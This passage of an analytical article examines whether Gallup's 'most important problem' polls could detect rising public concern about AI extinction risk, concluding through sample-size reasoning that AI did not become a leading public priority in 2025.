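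Combining polls helps, but even with exact counts from a full year of interviews on each side of the change, the smallest detectable rise would be about 0.2 points, equivalent to roughly 1 in 28 of the newly concerned naming AI as a top problem. Detecting a rise of 0.06 points would take about 170,000 interviews on each side, or 13 years of monthly polls before the change and 13 years after it at Gallup's usual pace.

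In The Argument's poll, about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely put AI among their top two issues. If the newly concerned did so at the same rate, mentions of AI would rise by about 0.4 points, too little to detect by comparing two polls. The true figure would probably be lower, because people can be "somewhat concerned" about extinction without thinking it likely.

Gallup's flat results are therefore what one would expect whether the rise in concern was real or noise. They also can't show whether worry about extinction, deepfakes or schoolwork caused the rise, since none of these worries would have produced enough answers to count.

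The figures limit how much AI's salience could have grown. Gallup's category stood below 0.5% in October and November 2025, so even if it was at zero in March, its published share rose by less than half a point. Concern about extinction rose by six points over the same period. Sampling error makes that limit less exact, but the increase in salience would still be around a point at most.

This is enough to reject the claim that AI became a leading public priority in 2025. Leading problems score far higher than AI on Gallup's question. Immigration gained ten points in one month in early 2026, a change Gallup easily detected. A one-point rise for AI would have been hard to see in any one poll and would have left AI level with problems that almost nobody considers the country's most important.
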